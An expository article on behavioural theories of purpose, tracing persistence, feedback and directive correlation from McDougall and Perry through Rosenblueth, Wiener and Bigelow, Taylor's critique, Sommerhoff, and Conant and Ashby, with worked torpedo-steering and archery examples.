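# Defining Purpose as Persistence Toward an End Despite Disturbance

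## What it means to define purpose by behaviour

Teleology is the study of ends and purposes. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in a Latin treatise of 1728. One modern family of theories tries to define purpose without mentioning minds, plans or designers. In these theories, a system has a goal when it keeps reaching the same end despite disturbances, whatever gave it that end. The best-known versions came from the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow in 1943, from Gerd Sommerhoff in his book *Analytical Biology* in 1950, and from the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby in 1952.

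A target-seeking torpedo turns when its target ship turns, and keeps correcting its course until it hits the ship or runs out of fuel. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls down, swings back and forth and settles at the bottom. If it is pushed up the side, it settles there again. A guinea pig lifted out of its nest and put down on the grass runs back to the nest.

Most people would say that the guinea pig has a purpose and the marble has none. They might hesitate over the torpedo, which is certainly for something, though perhaps only because naval engineers wanted a ship sunk. A behavioural theory decides such cases only by what the object does, including what it would do if circumstances interfered with it in various ways. It does not consider how the object works inside, where it came from, or whether reaching its destination makes any difference to the object itself.

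### The problem of future causes

Such a theory is appealing partly because it could rescue a concept many scientists had given up. An ordinary causal explanation cites an earlier event, as when we say that the marble is rolling because someone let it go. An explanation by purpose seems to cite a later one. The guinea pig is running because of its arrival at the nest, which has not happened yet. If a hawk takes the animal halfway, it never arrives, and its run would have had a cause that never existed. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wrote in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that teleology had a bad name chiefly because its older definition implied a cause later in time than its effect.

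Physical laws allow inference from the present to the past as readily as to the future, but this symmetry does not extend to the order in which things happen. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry used a falling body to test whether purpose could be ordinary causation read backwards. The body's speed obeys the law v = gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time since the fall began. That elapsed time fixes the present speed, whether the body goes on falling for another second or hits the ground at once. One can work out the earlier speeds from the present one, but only by assuming that the present speed depends on the time before it. Perry applied the same reasoning to bodies that come to rest, and it also applies to the marble. The moment of rest may strike an onlooker as special, but the earlier motion no more happens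 for the sake of that moment than for the sake of any other.

Another solution is to explain purposeful behaviour by a cause that precedes it, such as a person's intention to go home or a genetic program that guides an animal's behaviour. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that both proposals remove the threat of backward causation. They do so by making purpose depend on something inside the system.

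A behavioural definition treats purpose as a pattern across many occasions and does not treat the end as a cause. An observer could put a guinea pig down north of its nest, then south of it, then with a plank in the way, and record where it finishes each time. If the movements differ but the finishing place stays the same, that place is the animal's end. Each movement can still have ordinary prior causes in nerve and muscle. A hawk that interrupts one trial is not a difficulty for this definition, because the pattern across the other trials remains.

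Rosenblueth and colleagues declared purposefulness, in their sense, "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on the history of these ideas, finds the remark very odd and considers three readings. The trio may have meant to contrast causes that run in a line with causes that run in a loop. They may have meant that purpose only describes behaviour, without explaining it. Nahas thinks it most likely that they assigned causes to the study of a thing's inner workings and purposes to the study of how it interacts with its surroundings. On that reading, worrying about backward causes confuses two kinds of inquiry.

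Either of the last two readings seems to have a drawback. Someone who says that the guinea pig ran *in order to* get home usually means to explain the running, and a record of where it ended up does not obviously do that. Perry had already seen the difficulty. Even if the effects of the surroundings on an organism and the organism's response always combine to produce the same result, it follows only that "the response occurs because of the stimulus". To say that it occurs because of the result, one would have to show that the result affects whether the response happens. A behavioural theorist can reply that the word "purpose" was only meant to pick out a class of systems, and that the explanation can come later. That position is coherent, but most people expect the word to convey more than that.

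### Terms

A *perturbation* is a change, from outside or inside, that would push a system away from an end if uncorrected. The ship's swerve is a perturbation for the torpedo, and so is a partly jammed rudder. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a course toward the end after a perturbation. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. Okasha traces persistence and plasticity to the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, whose stock example was how the human body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent. Nagel defined persistence a little more strictly, because he required the correction to come from adjustments inside the system.

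*Equifinality* is the arrival of a system at the same final state from different initial states. It is easily confused with plasticity, but it concerns only the initial and final states, while plasticity can also appear in the route between them. The marble is a clear case of equifinality, but its route does not show plasticity. If a matchbox is wedged against the side of the bowl, a marble that comes to rest behind it stays there, whereas the guinea pig goes round an obstacle. A simple torpedo falls somewhere between the two, since it can follow a ship through a long series of turns but cannot get past a net.

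*Tenacity* is how large, varied and prolonged a disturbance a pursuit can survive. Because it has these three dimensions, it does not always give a single ranking of systems. The marble will return after a thousand pushes, which the guinea pig cannot do, but the marble can cope with almost no other kind of disturbance. Every pursuit also fails if the disturbance is severe enough. Ashby (1952) remarks in *Design for a Brain* that a mechanism which keeps an animal's vital quantities steady may save its life under moderate disturbances and still fail under a severe one. Failure under a severe disturbance is therefore weak evidence that a system was not pursuing the end.

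The remaining distinction concerns whose end it is. An *intrinsic purpose* is an end that belongs to the system itself, on most accounts because the system's own continuation depends on it. A *derived purpose* is an end that a system has only because a designer or user gave it that end. Nahas finds the contrast in Aristotle and Kant and illustrates it with a knife, which is for cutting because its maker or user wants something cut, whereas an organism's own activity is directed at its growth, reproduction and survival. By this standard the guinea pig's end is intrinsic, since an animal that cannot get back to shelter may not survive long. The torpedo's end is derived, and reaching it destroys the torpedo. The marble has neither kind of purpose, because nobody gave it the bottom of the bowl as an end and its continued existence does not depend on getting there.

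Rosenblueth and colleagues call the target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" to contrast it with a gun, which a person can fire at random. Seeking the target is part of how the torpedo itself works, through negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal drives action that shrinks the gap. The torpedo's purpose can therefore be intrinsic in the 1943 paper's sense and derived in the sense that comes down from Aristotle and Kant, without contradiction. A purely behavioural test cannot show that a purpose is derived, because the torpedo's track through the water would look the same whoever, or whatever, had given it a target.

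### McDougall, Perry and Russell

The idea that persistence distinguishes purpose is older than the 1943 paper. The British psychologist William McDougall used it in *Psychology* (1912), which defined its subject as the science of the behaviour of living things. He chose striving toward an end as the mark of behaviour because anyone could observe it without first accepting a theory of the soul. He contrasted a billiard ball, which moves only when pushed and rolls until it loses its momentum or a cushion turns it, with a guinea pig on a grass plot, which runs back to its hole. If someone pushes the guinea pig another way, it turns back, and it tries to get round or over any obstacle, persisting "until it achieves its end or until its energy is exhausted". McDougall saw the same pattern in a dog that travels miles to reach home, an amoeba chasing its prey, and even embryos that recover their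 normal proportions after an experimenter has cut them in half.

The comparison depends partly on the billiard table being flat. In a bowl, the ball would also have turned back after every push, and only the obstacle would have distinguished it from the guinea pig. Forty years later, Ashby quoted the whole passage and commented that McDougall could hardly have chosen an example that showed the features of stability more clearly. By stability Ashby meant a property that a pendulum also has, so he was connecting life and mechanism with an example McDougall had used to separate them.

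Perry's paper comes closest to the later theories. It separates a tendency *to* equilibrium from a tendency to *maintain* equilibrium. A clock running down has only the former. It would have the latter if it carried an extra mechanism that rewound the spring whenever the tension ran out, and the proof that a system has such a mechanism is that its action regularly makes up for varying disturbances. Perry wrote the general pattern as

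E + R = C

where E is what the environment does, R is the response, and C is a result that follows a constant rule. In the simplest case C is zero: if an open window takes three degrees of warmth out of a house, the furnace puts three degrees back. The sum can also hold over a stretch of time and fail at each moment within it. A migrating bird starts south before the cold has done it any harm, and only the flight as a whole offsets the winter as a whole.

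Thermostats and steam-engine governors qualify, but a candle flame does not. The flame recovers its shape after a gust because the gust stops and the original causes carry on; it does nothing to oppose the gust. Perry called it "accidental", as far as the mechanism itself is concerned, that human beings designed thermostats and governors. He saw no absolute objection to using the word "purpose" for every case that qualifies, but he preferred to keep it for adjustment that the system can modify, and later tied it to learning. This restricts the kind of mechanism but does not itself exclude machines.

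The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell gave the fullest list of marks in a book of 1945, one chapter of which is now available in abridged form as Russell's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). His five marks are these:

1. Action stops when the system reaches the goal.
2. Action usually continues if the system has not reached it.
3. The action may vary: if one method fails the organism may try others, or make more use of those that still work.
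4. The organism can reach the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings, so that the end is more constant than the method.
5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

Russell supported the list with many cases, some of which are good tests. A beetle on its back stops struggling if given something to cling to, which suggests that it stops because it has reached the end-state, not because it has completed a routine. A northern flicker, a woodpecker that usually lays five to nine eggs, laid 71 in 73 days when a collector kept taking eggs from the nest. A newt that has lost the lens of its eye grows another from the edge of the iris, a tissue that plays no part in forming the lens in the embryo.

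Russell was the strictest of the three about what can have a purpose. He held that directiveness is "shared by no inorganic system". McDougall also treated purposive behaviour as the mark of living things, but as a working criterion. He allowed that science might one day find signs of it in inorganic nature or explain all of it mechanically. Perry did not confine the pattern to living things.

Russell's own marks of purpose do not obviously support his restriction. He conceded that a stone rolling downhill comes to a definite end, and that an inorganic system may reach the same equilibrium from different starting points. He thought the distinctive feature was active persistence, with alternative means, in the face of difficulties. Yet the torpedo persists actively, and Perry had published his thermostat example 28 years earlier. The torpedo shows little variety of method, but neither do the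 sparrows Russell describes, which rebuilt their nest in the same gutter each time someone cleared it away. To exclude machines, he had to add an element of "effort or striving", which an observer can only infer from the other marks.

The addition suggests that Russell took the marks to be signs of something further. Okasha distinguishes in general terms between what makes a process goal-directed and how anyone can tell that it is. Defining purpose by behaviour answers both questions in the same way, but critics of this approach think the questions need separate answers. Tenacity may be what purpose consists in, so that whatever holds to an end against enough disturbance has that end. It may instead be useful but fallible evidence of purpose, where some other fact, such as an inner goal state or a causal history, gives the system its end. Or it may be an effect of purpose, in that a system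 with ends of its own holds to them because they are its own.

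## Purpose as error correction: Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow

The 1943 paper grew out of an attempt to shoot down aeroplanes. In September 1940, at the height of the German air raids on Britain, Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to volunteer. According to Najafi and Galison (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, he spent the next few years on what he called the anti-aircraft predictor. A shell takes time to reach its height, so a gunner who aims directly at the aeroplane will miss it. The predictor had to work out from tracking data where the aeroplane would be when the shell arrived. It did not succeed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the present state and an intended one. For a gunner, that is the gap between the aeroplane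 and the bursting shells.

Julian Bigelow worked with Wiener on the predictor. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, and *The Engineering of Purpose* traces his interest in self-regulation to his work at Harvard with Walter Cannon, who studied how the body keeps its temperature and blood pressure steady. Together, the three men proposed that the same analysis applied to a torpedo, a cat and a person reaching for a glass of water.

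### Four divisions of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues define an object's output as any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input as any outside event that changes it. They take a behaviouristic approach, which studies the relations between output and input, rather than a functional one, which studies the object's internal organisation. They define behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. This covers almost everything that happens, so they divide behaviour four times.

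The first division concerns the source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy in its output. It is passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as when someone throws a stone, or stays outside the object throughout, as in the soaring flight of a bird. This excludes the marble in the bowl, which moves only because someone has lifted or pushed it. The torpedo, by contrast, carries its own fuel, and the guinea pig gets its energy from food it has eaten. Excluding the marble helps the theory, because its return to the bottom otherwise looks much like goal-seeking.

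The classification handles the soaring bird less well. A gull may ride the wind back to its nest and correct for every gust on the way, yet soaring flight is the paper's own example of passive behaviour, and only active behaviour can be purposeful in this scheme. Where the power comes from and what does the steering seem to be separate questions, but the classification makes the second depend on the first.

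The second division separates purposeful from random behaviour. An act is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object comes into a "definite correlation", in time or space, with another object or event. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow concede that "may be interpreted" is vague enough to make the distinction look useless, and they later call their own definition "operationally largely meaningless". They keep the concept because of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to drink, not which muscles to contract or in what order. They call the purpose of such an act a physiological fact. They think it also explains why physiologists had made so little progress with voluntary movement, because stimulating the motor cortex activates the output pathways without triggering a purpose.

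This is an odd foundation for a behaviouristic definition. The purpose a person selects before moving is not an output, and the person knows of it without studying how output relates to input. The argument bases the concept of purpose on human awareness, then applies the word to machines that nobody claims are aware.

Not every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock is designed for a use and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed toward any final condition. A gun is not purposeful either. Rózsahegyi's Hungarian article on the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal", *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (1969), contrasts the gun with a target-seeking torpedo more clearly than the original paper does. If someone who knows nothing about guns pulls the trigger by accident, the gun works exactly as it would in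 a hunter's hands, whether or not the bullet hits anything. The target has no effect on the gun's operation. But when a ship comes within range of the torpedo, the torpedo's whole operation changes, and nobody can describe what it then does without mentioning the ship.

The 1943 paper's phrase "intrinsically purposeful" refers only to this influence of the target. The torpedo itself is no better or worse off whether it hits or misses, and the philosopher Hans Jonas later attacked the theory on roughly this point.

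The third division is based on feedback, a word that engineers used in two ways. In the broad sense, part of a machine's output returns to it as input. If the returning part adds to the signal, the feedback is positive, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the system howls. The paper uses the narrower sense, negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the action. A toilet cistern is a familiar example, and *The Engineering of Purpose* recommends lifting the lid to watch. A flush lowers the water, so the float sinks and opens a valve. Water then comes in and lifts the float, which shuts the valve again.

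Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under this kind of control. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signals from the goal are needed at some time to direct it. Yet they also keep a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, in which no signal from the goal modifies the action once it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog belongs to this class because it ends before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles to alter it.

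The snake is not much of a problem. It saw the frog before it struck, so signals from the goal did direct its behaviour at some time, and if it misses it may aim better on the next attempt. The other example is harder to count as purposeful. Someone has set a machine to hit a luminous object, but the machine is insensitive to light, so no signal from the goal reaches it. A pistol clamped in a vice and pointed at a lamp fits the same description, yet a few paragraphs earlier Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had said that attaining a goal is not intrinsic to the performance of a gun. It is probably best to read "purposeful" as covering anything an observer might reasonably regard as aimed, and to treat the narrower "teleological" as the paper's actual theory. They say that the restriction gives "teleological" its precision.

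The last division is between predictive and non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to and shows no sign of extrapolating the source's path. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target, and shooting with a bow or a sling is of a higher order still. Prediction also depends on the senses. A bloodhound on a trail cannot predict, since smell indicates distance but not time. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that other mammals may be limited to low orders of prediction while people can reach quite high ones, which would make part of the gap between them a matter of degree.

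Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow do not claim that this is the only way to classify behaviour. They admit that each division arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature and leaves a shapeless remainder. They favour the classification because it applies to both machines and organisms. Some narrow kinds of behaviour may occur only in one or the other (no known animal rolls on wheels), but they had found no qualitative difference that would require separate methods of study.

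### A steering example

Wiener later called the new field cybernetics, from a Greek word that roughly means steersmanship. Rózsahegyi describes how a ship's power steering works. One unit turns the position of the wheel into a voltage, another does the same for the rudder, and a third subtracts one voltage from the other. The amplified difference drives the motor that moves the rudder, so the rudder stays where it is when the difference is zero.

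A simplified torpedo shows what follows from such an arrangement. Let the error be the angle, in degrees, between the torpedo's heading and the direction of its target. At each step the steering removes a fraction *k* of the error, and something outside, such as a current, may add a disturbance:

error at next step = (1 − *k*) × error now + disturbance

Engineers call *k* the gain. Here are three runs that start 40 degrees off course.

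| Step | *k* = 0.5, no disturbance | *k* = 2.5, no disturbance | *k* = 0.5, steady push of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | −60 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 5 | −135 | 13.75 |
| Later | approaches 0 | keeps growing | approaches 10 |

In the first run, the torpedo halves its error at each step. In the second, it always turns the right way, but so far that each correction leaves a larger error on the other side. With a moderate overshoot, such as *k* = 1.5, the errors still shrink (40, −20, 10, −5). They die away as long as *k* is between 0 and 2.

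The third run is perhaps the least expected, because the torpedo corrects constantly but never gets back on course. The error stops changing when each correction equals the push, or *k* × error = disturbance. Here the error must be 5 ÷ 0.5, or 10 degrees. Similarly, the water in a cistern with a slow leak settles slightly below the proper line, because the float has to hang low enough to keep the valve partly open. A controller of this simple kind needs some error to produce a correction, unlike a device that senses the disturbance itself and cancels it before any error appears.

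Raising the gain reduces the remaining error, to about 2.6 degrees at *k* = 1.9 for the same push. But the steering is then close to the limit at which its swings stop dying away, and ten steps after a single knock of 40 degrees it is still 14 degrees off. Prediction works better. A target that turns steadily by 5 degrees per step has the same effect as the current, and a torpedo that only follows it will trail by 10 degrees. If the torpedo can estimate the turn and allow for it in advance, as the cat does with the mouse, the lag disappears.

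The rudder's range matters as well as the gain. Suppose the rudder can change the heading by at most 15 degrees in one step. A push of 5 degrees per step is within that range. Against a push of 20, the rudder turns as far as it can and the error still grows by 5 degrees at every step, from 40 to 45 and then 50. Increasing the gain won't help, because the rudder is already at its limit.

The torpedo's tenacity therefore depends on how strongly it corrects errors, how far its rudder can move and how well it can anticipate. Where the goal came from makes no difference, since an animal with the same steering would also go through the sequence 40, 20, 10, 5. A larger rudder would make the torpedo more tenacious without making the end any more its own. If tenacity is evidence that a system has ends of its own, it must be because of something more than how well the system corrects errors.

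The run with *k* = 2.5 resembles a human disorder described in the 1943 paper. A patient with disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, shows no obvious disturbance while at rest. But when the patient is asked to carry a glass of water from the table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with a light-seeking machine that overshoots, receives an even stronger signal from the other side, and overshoots by more. They suggested that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback mechanisms of purposeful movement. This was a good use of the theory because it turned a loose analogy with machines into a proposal that physiologists could investigate.

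The patient plainly means to drink, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow write that the purpose goes unfulfilled. But the hand does not return to a course toward the mouth. It gets further and further off course. One can still infer the goal from the direction of the corrections, since each opposes the current error. Correcting errors is therefore different from persisting toward an end, and a theory that defines purpose as error correction will sometimes find a purpose where a theory based on persistence finds none. In the patient's case, the error-correction theory gives the better answer.

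### The exchange with Taylor

In October 1950 the journal *Philosophy of Science*, which had published the original paper, printed an attack on it by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder by Taylor.

Some of the objections barely weaken the account. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a perfectly still object behaves whenever something near it moves. A gatepost, for example, would be behaving when a cow walked past. That is true, but the gatepost supplies no energy, so its behaviour could not be classed as purposeful.

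He also noticed that the paper uses the word "correlation" only once and never defines it. The word ordinarily means that two things stand in some relation to each other, but it can also mean that the relation holds constantly between things of certain kinds. Taylor thought the choice would not alter the argument, but it seems to matter a lot. In the loose sense, every process that stops has reached a goal. Rózsahegyi's example is a wall clock that stops at eleven. Its hands are in a definite position, but nobody supposes that the clock had been working toward it. The stricter sense excludes the clock. If the ship were put in fifty different places, the torpedo would end up at the ship each time, but there is nothing we could move that would make the clock's hands stop in a matching position. So the objection works against the definition as written, which mentions one final condition, but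 not against a version that compares many trials.

The towed torpedo is a more serious problem. Taylor imagined a torpedo attached to a ship by a wire from its nose. It follows the ship through every turn and comes back into line when something knocks it aside. If the wire draws it in, it eventually hits the ship. It seems to qualify as teleological, although it has no guidance. Taylor restated negative feedback as a process in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose what it is doing, and a taut wire fits that description quite well.

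A defender can answer that the torpedo's behaviour is passive because the ship pulls it. But suppose an engine drives the torpedo forward and the wire only pulls its nose round. The torpedo then supplies most of the energy itself, yet the correction still comes from the wire. The natural response is that a guidance signal triggers a correction that the torpedo powers, while the wire makes the correction by force. That distinction seems right, but it concerns how the mechanism works, which a behaviouristic study was supposed to leave out.

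The steering formula cannot make the distinction either. A marble in a bowl of treacle, sliding half the remaining distance to the bottom every second, would produce the numbers in the first column of the table. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, raises the same difficulty by comparing a pendulum that returns to rest with a woodpecker hunting for grubs. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that Taylor and other critics had mostly attacked the paper's black-box behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the concept of feedback largely on intuition. The towed torpedo suggests that relying on intuition was a mistake. The objection succeeds against a purely behavioural definition, but it is much weaker if the theory may refer to signals and stored energy inside the system.

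Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply was strongest where it compared people with machines. They imagined a car following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. The man would be in the same danger, and an engineer would draw the same feedback loop for both cars.

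Taylor conceded in his rejoinder that the reply had removed some of his difficulties. He remarked that the thesis was hardly new, since Perry had discussed a virtually identical one more than thirty years earlier. He also accepted the complaint that he had offered no conception of purpose himself, and now gave one based on belief and desire. He used both words broadly, so a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. In a footnote he added that an agent can know its purpose without watching its own behaviour. The driver knows what he is trying to do before the car has moved, and nothing in the mechanical car obviously corresponds to this. The ordinary concept of purpose therefore has a use that the behavioural definition does not capture, though the definition may still pick out a real class of systems. This is awkward for Rosenblueth,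 Wiener and Bigelow, who had themselves based the concept on the awareness of voluntary activity.

The remaining objection is Taylor's doubt that one could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener, according to Rózsahegyi, replied that human aims were irrelevant and named the machines' own goals: the source of the sound for a sound-guided torpedo, the light for a light-seeking device, and the rabbit for a mechanical dog that chases it.

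These are all objects, whereas the 1943 paper had defined a goal as a final condition. The philosopher Israel Scheffler, whose criticism Rózsahegyi reports, explained this shift. Signals from the goal are supposed to guide the behaviour while it is going on, and only an object that is already there can send them, because a final condition does not exist yet. A search for something that does not exist would then have no goal. An object alone cannot be the goal either. Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed that a light-sensitive device might avoid the light instead of seeking it. The light sends the same signals in both cases, yet the two devices surely have different goals. Rózsahegyi concludes that the goal has to be a relation between the device and the object, and that the device's construction determines which relation it is.

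Rózsahegyi further argues that because human beings construct the device, no one can explain its goal without referring to their own goals as its makers. This argument is less convincing. The designer's intentions explain why the torpedo is wired as it is, but an engineer who found one on a beach could test it to work out what it steers toward. An amoeba has no designer, and Rosenblueth and colleagues placed its behaviour in the same feedback class.

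Taylor's doubt is harder to dismiss when the behavioural test identifies a goal that nobody intended. Suppose the ship's crew drops a noise-maker overboard and the torpedo turns and hits that instead. For the navy this is a failure, because the target was the ship. By the behavioural test, the torpedo has done what it normally does, which is steer toward the loudest sound, and anyone who says it was fooled is judging it by the navy's purpose. So the theory lets us identify a goal without referring to human purposes, but it may not be the goal people had in mind when they called the torpedo purposeful.

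Further tests might change the goal we attribute to the torpedo again. If the torpedo steers by comparing two underwater microphones, an experimenter could feed artificial signals to both and show that it turns until the readings are equal, even with no source of sound in the water. The most accurate name for its goal would then be "equal readings". That is a condition inside the torpedo, but the 1943 definition required a correlation with some other object or event.

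## Purpose as matched response: Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not explain "correlation", a key word in their definition of a goal. Seven years later, in *Analytical biology*, Sommerhoff (1950) based a theory of purpose on it. In this theory, an action is directed toward an end when it varies with the circumstances in a way that leads to the same end. This definition does not depend on whether feedback, calculation or instinct makes the action vary.

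Suppose an archer is shooting while the wind keeps changing. A wind from the left carries her arrow 50 centimetres to the right, and a wind from the right carries it 50 centimetres to the left. She can aim at the centre of the target or 50 centimetres to either side of it. The target has a radius of 20 centimetres.

| Wind | Aim left | Aim at centre | Aim right |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | centre (hit) | 50 cm right (miss) | 100 cm right (miss) |
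| None | 50 cm left (miss) | centre (hit) | 50 cm right (miss) |
| From the right | 100 cm left (miss) | 50 cm left (miss) | centre (hit) |

Each wind has one aim that works, and that aim is not the same in all three. If the archer watches a flag and hits the target every time, she must be varying her aim with the wind. Sommerhoff called this kind of match *directive correlation*. The wind that moves the flag is the *coenetic variable* (from the Greek for "common"), the earlier factor that affects both the circumstances (how far the arrow will drift) and the response (where she aims).

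The definition can be written with letters from a later restatement by the engineer Roger Conant and Ashby. Let *d* be any value of the coenetic variable within a range D. It leads to circumstances φ(*d*) and a response ρ(*d*), which together produce the outcome ψ(φ(*d*), ρ(*d*)). Let G be the set of outcomes in which the system reaches the end. The response is directively correlated with the circumstances, with respect to G, if:

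1. Both the circumstances and the response change as *d* changes.
2. Every matched pair leads to the end: ψ(φ(*d*), ρ(*d*)) is in G for every *d* in D.
3. Mismatched pairs do not: if *d* and *d′* are different values in D, ψ(φ(*d*), ρ(*d′*)) is not in G.

The coenetic variable comes first, then the circumstances and the response, then the end. Nothing in the future has to act on the present.

Condition 3 excludes success that needs no matching. If the target had a radius of 60 centimetres, an archer who always aimed at the centre would hit it in every wind. The condition also excludes trivial ends, such as the arrow landing somewhere in the field, which happens in all nine cells of the table. As written, the condition is probably too strict. With the larger target, an archer who adjusts her aim would not meet it, because some mismatched pairs also hit. It seems enough to require that some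 mismatches fail.

This definition resolves several cases that were difficult for the 1943 classification. A snake's strike is too fast for feedback, but the frog's position when the snake looks affects both where the frog will be and where the snake strikes. The strike is therefore directively correlated even though the snake makes no correction mid-strike. A pistol clamped in a vice and pointed at a lamp is not directively correlated, because moving the lamp would not change the pistol's aim. A gull soaring back to its nest is, if it adjusts its wings to the gusts, since the definition does not depend on where the energy comes from.

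Directive correlation is less good at choosing between ends. The archer's aim is directively correlated with respect to hitting the target, but also to making a hole in the paper and to giving the groundsman a sheet of paper to replace. The correlation is always relative to some G, so an observer has to propose a G before testing for the correlation. Ashby seems to have noticed this. *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, an index to his private journals, includes a 1961 entry under "need for goal", with the comment that people often forget that planning must have a goal.

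### Range and time span

Directive correlation comes in degrees, and behaviour is more goal-directed when the range D is wider. An archer who has learned to allow for a wind from the left, but not from the right, succeeds in two of the three winds. Another archer may cope with all three, and with winds twice as strong.

As with tenacity, a single ranking is not always possible. One archer may cope with light winds from either side, while another copes with both light and strong winds, but only from the left.

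Any regulator can achieve only a limited degree of regulation. Ashby set out to measure that degree and show that it has a limit in a 1956 textbook, part of which *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety • Selection 11* (2019) reproduces. In the archery table, for example, if an injured shoulder leaves the archer with only two of her three aims, she can hit the target in at most two of the three winds, however well she reads the flag.

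The definition also leaves open how long before the response the coenetic variable acts. This interval separates moment-to-moment action from learning and from inherited adaptation, and the guinea pig on the lawn shows all of them:

- **Action.** The guinea pig sees where it is and runs toward the nest. The interval is a second or two.
- **Learning.** It knows the way because of what it met on earlier outings. If the nest had been behind the shed, it would have learned to run there. The interval is days or weeks.
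- **Inherited adaptation.** It bolts for cover in the open partly because hawks hunted its ancestors. The presence of hawks over many generations affects both the danger it faces now and the tendency it was born with.

A longer interval gives the match more time to fail. Birds on islands without predators often lose their fear, and when cats arrive, the inherited response no longer suits the circumstances. An obstacle is much less likely to change in the second between a runner seeing it and reaching it.

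The inherited case also raises the question of whose end it is. The lineage changed in response to the number of hawks in the past, because animals that stayed in the open left fewer descendants. No guinea pig adjusted its own response to that number. Strictly speaking, then, this correlation belongs to the lineage, though most people would say the animal has the end of staying alive.

### Conant and Ashby's five parts

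Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, turned Sommerhoff's theory into a general scheme for regulation. They illustrated it with an airport and with a hunter shooting at a flying pheasant.

| Part | Hunter and pheasant | Airport |
|---|---|---|
| D, the disturbances | the bird's angle, the hunter's posture, wind and lighting | snow, varying demand, mechanical emergencies |
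| R, events in the regulator | variables in the hunter's brain | events in the control tower |
| S, events in the rest of the system | the movements of bird and gun | positions of aircraft, fuel left in their tanks |
| Z, all possible outcomes | hits and misses | everything that may happen, good or bad |
| G, the good outcomes | the shot hits the bird | the outcomes that effective regulation ensures |

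D is Sommerhoff's coenetic variable. It can include internal disturbances, such as the hunter being off balance when the bird appears. R is a good regulator if, for every value of D, it combines with S to give an outcome in G. The variables need not be numerical or change smoothly, and some can depend on earlier events, so the scheme also applies to regulators with memory.

This test is weaker than directive correlation because it keeps condition 2 but drops the requirement that mismatched pairs fail. The archer who always aims at the centre of an oversized target counts as a good regulator, although she regulates nothing. That may not matter to an engineer who wants to know whether the outcome will be good, but a theory of purpose needs to distinguish success through matching from success that would have happened without it.

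For the theorem in their title, Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), instead. Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. An archer whose arrows always land exactly one metre to the left of the centre scores as well as one who always hits it. This version defines regulation by the constancy of the outcomes, without reference to an end.

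According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that makes the scatter as small as possible gives one response to each state of S. Suppose the archer sometimes aims left and sometimes at the centre in the same wind, with different results. She could reduce the scatter by favouring whichever result is more common over all her shots, so it is not yet at its minimum. Once every aim she uses in that wind gives the same result, she can keep one and drop the rest. Conant and Ashby say that the regulator is then a model of the system. For the archer, this "model" could be a list of three aims, one for each wind, and need not be a picture of the range in her head.

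### Regulation without visible error

An archer who reads the flag corrects for the wind before shooting, which Conant and Ashby call cause-controlled regulation. The torpedo in the earlier steering example reduced an error only after it occurred, which they call error-controlled regulation. They argue that error-controlled regulation is demonstrably inferior because it cannot remove all variation from the outcome.

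Their example is a cow. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. If ice-cold air blows past a cow with a sensitive thermometer in its brain, however, the temperature there rises without falling first. Nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body starts producing heat before the blood can cool, so the error-controlled centre acts only as a reserve.

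The same goes for the torpedo, which settled 10 degrees off course in a steady current. If a torpedo that started on course could sense the current and turn against it by the same amount at every step, it would stay on course, and its record would look exactly like that of a torpedo in still water.

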